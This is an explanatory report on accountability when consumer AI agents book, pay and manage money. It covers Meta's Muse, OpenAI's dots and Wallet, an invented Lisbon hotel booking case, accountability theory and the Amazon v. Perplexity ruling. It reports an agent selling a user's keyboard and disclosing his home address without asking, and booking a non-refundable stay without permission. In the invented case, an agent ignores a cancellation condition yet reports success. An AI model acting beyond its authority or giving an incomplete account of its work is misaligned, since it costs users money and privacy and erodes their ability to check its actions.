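# AI agents that book, pay and manage money for users: where accountability is missing

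## How AI agents book, pay and manage money for users

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a user's goal. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. An agent connects the model to other software so that the model's output can reserve a hotel room, charge a card or send a message to a stranger. In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering such agents to consumers, who use them to book travel, buy goods, sell belongings and monitor their bills.

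AI agents that spend users' money will sometimes make mistakes. When a human travel agent books the wrong room, the customer knows whom to call, and contracts and past court decisions settle most disputes. With an AI agent, it is much less clear who has to explain the mistake, who bears the loss, and whether the software, the payment rules or the law can settle either point. In a joint report of September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, wrote that consumers do not know whether they have any protection or whom to approach when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026).

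### From answering to acting

Someone who asks a chatbot for a cheap hotel gets a list, then goes to a booking site, picks a room and pays. An agent does those steps for the user. It runs on the same language models as a chatbot but runs them in a loop, as the Associated Press explained in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*.

Each turn of the loop starts with a text that contains the user's goal, the agent provider's standing instructions, a list of available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model reads this text and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a single request to outside software such as "find rooms in this city on these dates". Ordinary program code around the model sends the request and waits. The tool call ends when the result comes back, and the code adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the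 longer text and chooses the next step. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer, when it reaches a limit set by the provider, or when the user interrupts it.

A payment can take the same form as any other tool call, such as a request for tomorrow's weather. OpenAI describes the steps in its instructions for merchants who sell inside ChatGPT, a feature so far open only to select marketplaces. When the customer presses the buy button, ChatGPT uses a tool call named "complete_checkout" to send the merchant's server a code that stands for the payment method. The server then collects the money and returns the finished order.

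Most shops and hotels have no such interface, so the agent uses their websites as a person would. It opens a browser on a computer in the provider's data centre, reads the page, clicks and fills in forms. Each click is again a tool call. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a product of this kind that worked on its own virtual computer and asked for permission before consequential actions.

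Developers rarely write all of this from scratch. They use an agent framework, which is a set of software kits and protocols for building agents and connecting them to other systems. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* describes one such kit, with a visual canvas for laying out the steps of an agent's work, a registry where administrators manage its connections to data and tools, and a ready-made chat window. Two protocols come up often in this field. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format in which any service can present its tools to any agent, so a bank or a shop needs to build only one connection (an "MCP server") for all agents. Agent2Agent, which Google published in 2025, is a format for communication between agents. One agent can use it to look up what another can do, hand it a task and follow the task's progress.

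### The parties to one purchase

A single purchase by an agent involves at least six parties. The user wants the purchase and owns the money. The agent provider offers the agent to the user and runs the loop. The model developer trained the agent's language model. The merchant sells the goods or the room. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the payment message between banks. The user's bank, which issued the card, approves the charge and bills the user.

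The provider of an agent is often also the developer of its model, as with Meta and OpenAI. But a provider can also license a model from another company, or use several. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, markets its Computer tool as able to split a task into parts and give each part to the model that suits it, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*. In that arrangement, the company the user has a contract with may not have made the component that caused an error.

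A booking site may also stand between the user and the hotel, and a payment processor such as Stripe usually stands between the merchant and the card network. The agent provider can partly choose its own role. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases through ChatGPT, states that OpenAI is not the "merchant of record". The shop keeps that role, which means it formally makes the sale and has to deal with refunds.

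### Three routes to the money

The oldest method is for the agent to log in to a website with the user's password, after which it can do whatever the user can do there. OpenAI's agents can sign in with credentials from 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, if the user permits it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). Providers have tried to keep passwords hidden from the model. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that credentials go into secure storage, where its agent can use them without seeing them. That protects the password from leaking but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in. The risk is clear with a bank login, and several large US banks have changed their terms to place it on customers who share one, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

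A second route gives the agent a card number or, more often now, a token, which is a substitute number that its issuer can restrict. Meta's agent pays with a single-use card number from Link, a wallet run by Stripe. Under the Delegated Payment Spec, the buyer first saves a payment method in ChatGPT. OpenAI then sends single-use payment details, with limits attached, directly to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a token tied to those limits, and OpenAI passes it to the merchant, who completes the sale. The token caps how much the agent can lose, whereas a password by itself sets no limit.

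The third route is an interface that the bank itself has opened for agents. In 2025, Grasshopper, a US digital bank for small businesses, began testing an MCP server that let clients ask Anthropic's assistant Claude about their accounts, according to Finextra's *Grasshopper Bank adopts Narmi's MCP server for AI business insights*. The report's examples are all questions, about a balance or the largest regular suppliers, and include no transfers. Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other firms' apps, provides a similar route. The user picks a bank and grants access through Plaid, and the app receives account data. On this route, the bank or the intermediary can decide what an agent may see and do, which neither can easily do when the agent logs in with the customer's own password.

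### What consumers can use in late 2026

As recently as June 2026, consumers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, according to Matt Maher, the founder of a technology research firm. He blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). OpenAI had already pulled back from Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for buying inside the chat.

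Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes the launch as one of the first times a major technology company had offered an agent to a mass market. The basic service is free, and Meta began with users in the United States. Users message Muse as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate a price, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before it buys anything or sends an email, and that a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. However, one user's Muse agreed to sell his keyboard and gave the buyer his home address without asking him, a case that made a Los Angeles Times headline.

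OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and the user can set which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). At first individuals needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and opened them to subscribers in Europe who had not had access before.

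On 13 November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which let dots pay through OpenAI's own wallet for the first time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* describes how a purchase works. The user stores a card once. When a dot reaches the checkout, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total, the card and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then generates a token, which the dot uses to pay, though the card's issuer can still refuse the charge. The wallet works only for US subscribers. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time, so nobody would review the individual purchase before the payment is made.

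Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type. Because the agent works inside the user's own browser, it can act without a password on sites where the user is already logged in. Its visit to an online shop can look to the shop like the customer's own.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have been more cautious with bank accounts, which their assistants can read but cannot move money from. Since 13 November, US users of Gemini, Google's assistant, can connect it to their accounts through Google Wallet and ask where their money goes, according to Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026). Anthropic released its tool for Claude a week earlier. Paying US subscribers connect their accounts through Plaid, and Claude can then read balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions, according to Mint's *Anthropic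 brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT's finance tool in May (Quartz, 2026) and extended it to free US users in October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Although OpenAI's dots can charge a user's card, the finance tool cannot make a transfer from the same user's bank account. A read-only tool cannot itself buy the wrong thing, but it can still cause harm through bad advice or leaked data.

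Merchants also limit what these products can do. Amazon, United Airlines and Delta have barred AI agents from shopping on their sites, according to Engadget.

### How many people let agents pay

Muse has had more than 10 million downloads since its launch, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Meta says in the same article that about a quarter of the people who have set up an account come back each day. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to FinanzNachrichten's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). These are the people to whom OpenAI can offer a dot, but the figures don't show how many have one.

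None of these figures counts purchases, and the little evidence on purchases is mixed. Perez wrote in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that shopping with AI help has become a top activity on Muse, while DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents. Both can be true if people mostly use agents to search and compare, then make the payment themselves.

Survey results fit that reading. PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a trade publication on payments, found that 50% of Americans had made a retail purchase with the help of AI and that 22% start their product research with an AI tool. Only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. In December the same firm reported that 62% of US consumers expect to shop with agents at least occasionally within two years. This is compatible with the 24% figure because it covers shopping in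 general, and PYMNTS' chief executive, Karen Webster, interpreted it as closer to browsing than to handing over the decision to buy. The 24% figure is the best available measure of willingness to let agents pay, but it is uncertain because it dates from September, before ChatGPT Wallet existed, so most respondents were judging something they had never tried.

### The Lisbon booking

This report uses one invented case as a test throughout. A user planning a trip to Lisbon tells an agent to book a hotel for two nights, for at most $400, with the right to cancel until the day before arrival. The user has stored a card with the agent provider and allowed the agent to complete this booking without asking for further approval.

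The agent begins with a tool call to a booking site. Suppose the site's search tool has fields for the city, the dates and the highest price, but none for cancellation. The agent enters the two nights and $400 as hard limits. The third condition, on cancellation, remains only in the text that the model reads, so it affects the choice only if the model takes it into account. From the list of rooms the site returns, the agent picks one that costs $380 for the two nights and looks good on location and reviews, but is listed as non-refundable lower down in its entry.

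The agent then sends the guest's name and a payment token limited to $400 to the site. The card network carries the charge to the user's bank, which approves it because the card is valid and the amount is within the limit. The hotel's system returns a confirmation number, and the agent tells the user that it has booked two nights in Lisbon for $380, under budget.

Nothing in this chain registered an error, and the mistake costs the user money only if the trip falls through. If that happens a week before arrival and the user asks for a refund, the hotel cites the terms of the rate it sold and keeps the $380.

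The hotel never saw the condition about cancelling, and the bank saw an amount and the merchant's name. Only the agent provider's systems held both the user's instruction and the room's terms, which the user did not see until it was too late. In a similar real case, an employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to internal Meta posts that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' article. That employee had not agreed to any booking, but the Lisbon user asked for one and got one that did not match the request, which makes it harder to say that the agent had no right to pay.

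The user might not have caught the mistake on a final approval screen. Asianet Newsable's list of the details users can review in ChatGPT Wallet does not include cancellation terms. A user who saw the hotel's name, two nights and a total of $380 would have had little reason to refuse.

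## What it means to hold someone accountable

The user in the Lisbon case wants someone to return the $380, explain why the agent ignored the condition about cancelling, and stop it from happening again. Whether anyone has to do these things is a question of accountability.

Scholars disagree about what accountability means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which counted 113 different conceptions of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gives a narrow definition that is easier to apply than most because an observer can check each part separately. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be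 a manager, a court or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A company that explains a failure only when it suits the company is not accountable in this sense, because nobody could demand the explanation or question it.

Bovens counts consequences as part of accountability, though some scholars would require only explanation and debate. For him, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum doesn't have to impose a sanction, and it may even approve of what the actor did. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, often cannot punish anyone but can still get people redress.

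Bovens wrote about public authorities in the European Union, but the idea also applies to people who handle other people's money. Cranefield and Oren cite research that traces one branch of accountability to the auditing of stewards, who managed an estate for its owner and had to show what they had done with the funds. An AI agent with access to a user's card similarly manages money on someone else's behalf.

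Accountability also differs from control, which includes orders and limits that someone sets in advance. The $400 cap on the payment token in the Lisbon case was a control. It worked as intended, but it gave the user neither an explanation nor a refund.

### Responsibility, liability, traceability and reliability

Four other notions often stand in for accountability, and each can exist without it.

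Responsibility can mean a duty to carry out a task or having caused an outcome. Cranefield and Oren use an example from the scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet on a bus and later marry because another passenger left the seat between them empty. The passenger is partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody will hold the passenger accountable for it.

Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay or to make good a loss. Suppose a booking company's terms promise a refund for any lost reservation. The company owes the money even if another firm caused the loss, and its software can pay without anyone finding out what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay overlooks much of what matters.

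Traceability means that someone can reconstruct what happened from records. A booking site's log might show that another guest took the last room two seconds before the agent's request arrived. The log is complete, but nobody did anything wrong or owes the user anything. Bovens similarly argues that transparency isn't enough for accountability, because open records help a forum do its work but don't create one.

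Reliability is how often a system does what it should. An agent could get 999 of 1,000 bookings right, but if its developer is anonymous, keeps no logs and gives no address, the customer whose booking went wrong would have nobody to ask.

Accountability can also exist without these four. In some parliamentary systems, a minister answers to parliament for a civil servant's mistake that the minister didn't know about. The minister may have to resign even if the department works badly, the files are missing and no court would order the minister to pay.

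An agent provider helps users by raising its success rate or storing more logs, but the Lisbon user still needs someone who is obliged to read the log and reply.

### Five questions to ask of a purchase

Bovens asks four questions about any accountability arrangement: who must answer, to whom, for what conduct, and why. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adapted his analysis to machine-learning systems and arrived at a similar list. For purchases by agents, it helps to ask separately about records and consequences, which gives five questions.

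1. Who answers? Some person or company must have a duty to explain, whether from a law, a contract or a position.
2. To whom? Someone must be entitled to ask. There may be several such forums with different standards. The user's bank would ask whether the user had authorised the charge, while the user asks whether the room matched the request.
3. For what? The forum needs a standard. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport. A passenger can't reasonably complain about a trip of 25 minutes just because 20 was possible. In the same way, the Lisbon user has no complaint if a $360 room was available, but does have one about the missing right to cancel.
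4. On what record? The actor can explain a decision only if somebody kept the relevant information.
5. With what consequence? The forum, or another body that acts on its findings, must be able to do something about a bad answer.

Suppose the user arranges the Lisbon trip in one of three ways. In the first, a human travel agent books the non-refundable room by mistake. In the second, a chat assistant wrongly tells the user that the room is cancellable, and the user books it. In the third, an AI agent books it, as in the original case. All three cases are invented. The table shows the answers one would expect when no special legal rule or contract applies.

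| Question | Human travel agent | Chat assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The travel agency that took the order | Unclear: the provider's system gave the advice, but the user made the booking | Unclear: the agent provider, the model developer and the booking site each played a part |
| To whom? | The customer | The user, if the provider handles complaints about answers | The user, and possibly the bank |
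| For what? | Ignoring a condition of the order | A false statement | Ignoring a condition, or only running a service that sometimes fails |
| On what record? | The customer's message, the booking and the employee's memory | The conversation, which the user can reread | The instruction and the log of tool calls, which the provider holds |
| With what consequence? | A refund, a lost customer or discipline for the employee | Perhaps a correction | Nothing agreed in advance |

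The travel agency may refuse to pay, but the customer knows whom to ask and can get an answer such as "I misread your email", which the agency can check against the email. With the chat assistant, it is unclear who would answer for a mistake and what would happen next. There is still a good record, and the user had a chance to read the hotel's terms before paying.

With an AI agent, the user has no chance to catch an error before the payment, because the agent pays without asking the user to decide. Evidence of the error is also harder to get, because the company that may be held accountable holds the records. Even what the provider owes the user is uncertain, since it could argue that it promised only access to an agent, not a correct booking.

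### Why computers make blame hard to place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in 1996. Cooper and colleagues explain that she started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's theory of blame, in which people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault. She identified four barriers that keep anyone from accepting that blame.

Her first barrier is "many hands": so many people contribute to a computer system that outsiders can't tell whose contribution caused the harm. In the Lisbon case, the booking site's designers left out a search field for cancellation, a developer trained the model that overlooked the condition, and the agent provider let the agent pay without a further check. The second barrier is that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, so an error that may have come from carelessness looks like bad luck. The third is that people use the computer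 as a scapegoat, as when an employee tells a customer that "the system" refused a request. The fourth is that software companies own and profit from their products while disclaiming liability in terms that users click through. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made all four barriers higher.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. The first is the most practical for a user because it doesn't require knowing which engineer made which choice. But Bovens had single organisations in mind. The Lisbon case may involve three or more companies, and the user still has to work out which one to approach.

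Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued more radically that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator along with the instructions. If someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division fails for machines that learn while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The maker could not have predicted what the lift would do after it had changed its own settings, and no operator gave it a wrong command. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone would be unjust,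 and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or deal with a gap in responsibility.

Unlike the lift in Matthias's example, the language model inside a consumer agent usually doesn't keep learning. But its choices depend on the text on the websites it visits, so its developer can't foresee a particular booking much better than the lift's manufacturer could foresee a particular delay.

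The main reply to Matthias is that he looks for control in the wrong place. Nobody controlled the choice of that Lisbon room, but the agent provider decided whether to offer the agent, whether to let it pay without a final check, and how thoroughly to test whether it follows cancellation terms. A forum can ask the provider about those decisions. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In another footnote he dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. That is a fair objection to blaming someone for a particular error, but a provider that expects three bookings in 100 to go wrong knows that some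 users will lose money and can plan for their complaints and refunds.

Accountability also doesn't require blame. Cooper and colleagues note that a society can designate someone as accountable for a harm they didn't directly cause, because they can afford to pay, can explain what happened, or hold a senior position. Matthias's argument therefore shows at most that nobody may deserve blame for a particular act, not that nobody can have a duty to explain the act and put it right. This reply works only if someone assigns that duty beforehand, through a law or a contract. Otherwise, a provider whose terms warn that agents make mistakes could use Matthias's footnote in its defence.

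People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that these operators protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Even so, when Elish wrote,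 the person facing possible criminal charges was the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone.

A user who approves a purchase could end up in a similar position. Elish mentions that Tesla proposed in 2015 that drivers confirm each automated lane change with the turn signal, which would have left the driver responsible. The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet could have the same effect, because the provider can say that the user agreed to the purchase, even if the screen left out the cancellation terms. An essay published by AIhub adds that people in this position also do unnoticed work before anything fails, because they correct the machine's errors and the machine gets the credit. A user who rereads the terms of every booking and corrects the agent's mistakes makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

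Elish chose a few accidents to illustrate an idea about public blame, mostly in the United States, and did not try to measure how often people are blamed this way or how courts decide. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the machine rather than the technicians, partly because months of inquiries had traced the fault to its software before the story broke. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, and a lost $380 will rarely make the news. The comparison is therefore strongest for the approval screen, where the user has formal authority but too little information to use it well.

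### Could an agent answer for itself?

All of these writers look for a person or an organisation to hold accountable. Elish's reason is that non-human entities cannot answer to society in ways that contribute to justice and the public good. Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier supports this approach, because people who blame the computer stop looking for those who built and deployed it. On this view, an agent's log can be used as evidence, but the agent itself cannot be held accountable.

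Cranefield and Oren ask what software would need to take part in accountability itself, both giving accounts and demanding them. They divide the process into three phases. The actor reports what it did, the forum questions it, and the forum then reaches a judgement and may choose a remedy.

They illustrate this with an invented earthquake in which robots deliver supplies, clear debris and rescue the injured. One delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and runs into an obstacle that is missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the injured get worse. A human operator asks the robot why it did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance.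 Days later several drones break down, and a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

To do this for the Lisbon booking, an agent would have to save the user's three conditions, the rooms on offer, the reasons for its choice and the result. Cranefield and Oren call such a record a "trace" and acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance how much detail a forum will need. After a complaint, the agent would have to select the relevant part of the trace, since few users could understand all of it. It would also need to answer follow-up questions, including hypothetical ones such as which room it would have chosen if the search tool had a cancellation filter.

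The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that a consumer agent can do all this. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for booking the room, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the choice. Cranefield and Oren list detecting sound explanations as one of the unsolved problems. For now, a user would do better to rely on a log that ordinary software recorded at the time than on the agent's later explanation.

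The last phase is even harder for an agent. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, paying compensation, punishing whoever is responsible, and preventing the failure from happening again. An agent might find another room or follow a new rule about cancellation terms. But it has no money of its own to repay $380, and punishment probably means nothing to software.

Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that lets a forum hold an actor to account. An agent that keeps good records and explains them honestly would have something like the virtue, but the mechanism would still need a person or company that can bear the consequences. The two views are compatible if the agent gives the explanation and the provider answers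 for the result. The danger is that a provider lets its agent handle the whole complaint, so that the user gets a clear explanation of the Lisbon booking but never reaches anyone who can refund it.

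## Whose act an agent's purchase is

In the Lisbon case, the hotel can keep the $380 only if the booking counts as the user's. People don't normally owe money under a contract that someone else made without their permission. The agent provider also benefits if the booking counts as the user's, because it can then claim that it only supplied software.

Attribution rules determine whose act an agent's action counts as. The law needs such rules even where no computer is involved, because a company can act only through others. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the law treats the sale as the shop's. The shop must hand over the coat even if the assistant misread the price, though it may raise the mistake with the assistant afterwards. Attribution therefore doesn't settle who was at fault or who ultimately bears the loss. The Lisbon booking could count as the user's act in a dispute with the hotel,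 and the agent provider could still owe the user compensation.

Whose act a purchase is also depends on the legal question. Courts may need to decide who accessed a computer system, who made a contract, or who made a false statement, and they can attribute the same click to a different person for each question.

### The view that an agent is a tool

The simplest answer treats an AI agent like a hammer or a washing machine. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

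1. Software is not a person, so in law it cannot be the one who acts.
2. Whatever a tool does is the act of the person who uses it.
3. The person who uses an AI agent is its user.
4. The agent's purchase is therefore the user's act.

This view always assigns the act to someone who can be identified and located, and a court can apply it without deciding whether a language model has intentions. The view also makes it harder to use the computer as a scapegoat, one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described.

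The official comments to the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for US state laws on electronic contracts, describe a program that acts for someone as that person's tool. They add that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

The premise that the user is the one who uses the agent is the weakest of the three, though it seems obvious. A hammer has only one user at a time, the person swinging it. With an AI agent, the user gives an instruction and the provider's computers run the loop that turns it into clicks and payments. One could just as well say that the provider uses the agent to perform a service, as a courier company drives a van to make a delivery that a customer ordered. If the provider is the one using the tool, the other two premises make the purchase the provider's act.

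### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser, which was shopping on Amazon at customers' request. The case produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

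Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and it lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar Californian law. The customers had let the agent into their accounts without Amazon's permission. Judge Milan Smith writes in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and repeated this after the launch. The dispute centred on the "user-agent string", a short label that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity decided not to send a label showing that an agent was active, which Amazon could have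 used to block it.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit. She had called the question close, but found strong evidence that Perplexity itself, through its Comet browser, was entering customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court paused the order just before it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

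The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer, as Google Chrome does. When a customer asks for a product on Amazon, Comet's agent, which the court calls the Assistant, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant follows them inside the browser, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon. Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the customer's computer, even though the instructions come from Perplexity's servers.

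Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. It argued that the Assistant has no intent beyond the user's instructions. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages and fills in forms, while the Assistant acts autonomously, and quoted Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it.

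Neither side had a precedent that fit the case. In 2016, the same appeals court had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But Smith noted that the court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had permission. In 2022, a lower court had found that BrandTotal did not access Facebook's computers when its browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users. But that extension only collected data, whereas the Assistant moves around the site.

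### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the injunction. Smith began with the anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" gains access. The word covers individuals and companies but not programs. However advanced the Assistant might be, he wrote, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

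That ruled out the Assistant but left both Perplexity and the customer as possible actors. The court therefore asked whether Perplexity used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had earlier defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but Smith concluded that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, which the customer had entered with the Assistant's help.

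Two other arguments supported this reading. First, because the law is mainly criminal, courts must interpret any real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, even in a civil lawsuit. Second, if Perplexity had broken in, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. These are good reasons to read a hacking law narrowly, but they matter much less in a dispute about a refund, where nobody risks prison.

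The court also had to weigh the harm to Amazon. Amazon had submitted declarations that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product for a customer. Smith found this too abstract to give it much weight. The case dealt with an agent's poor choices only as a threat to Amazon's reputation, and no customer who had lost money was a party to it.

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. He also left open whether a provider might control an agent in a way that meant the provider itself gained entry. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers agree to. *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, points out that the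 court was judging only whether Amazon was likely to succeed, before any trial. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns developers that the ruling is not a safe harbour, since shops can still sue for breach of contract or under other legal theories.

Amazon asked the appeals court for a new hearing on 18 August (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then went back to the district court with an amended complaint, which accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one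 claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### Who chose the steps

In its request for a new hearing, Amazon disputed that the user is the one using the agent. It gave the example of a customer who tells Comet to "order paper towels". MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's argument that Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then directs the Assistant to enter the Amazon store, present the customer's stored login and click through secured pages. Amazon argued that the customer never chose to visit Amazon and that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took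 all the actions."

The customer decided to buy paper towels, to use Comet to do it, and to let Comet use an Amazon login. People who give a general order usually leave the details to someone else, and the order is still theirs. An office manager who tells a colleague to get more paper has bought the paper, whichever shop the colleague goes to. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, argues that the court was right because users operate the tool.

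But the office example also counts against the tool view. The colleague chose the shop and would have to explain an absurd choice, such as paying ten times the usual price for a ream of paper. In Comet, such choices come from Perplexity's servers. The customer decides to buy something, and the provider's system decides most of the details. The appeals court had to choose between the customer and the provider because it was looking for the person who entered a computer system. Someone who wants to know why the agent bought the wrong thing can examine the decisions of both.

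In the Lisbon case, the user decided on the city, the nights, the price limit and the right to cancel. The provider's system chose the site, the search terms and the room. The user's decisions were all sensible, and the mistake lies entirely in the part the system handled. Calling the booking the user's act is reasonable in a dispute with the hotel, but it would hide the cause of the loss in a dispute with the provider.

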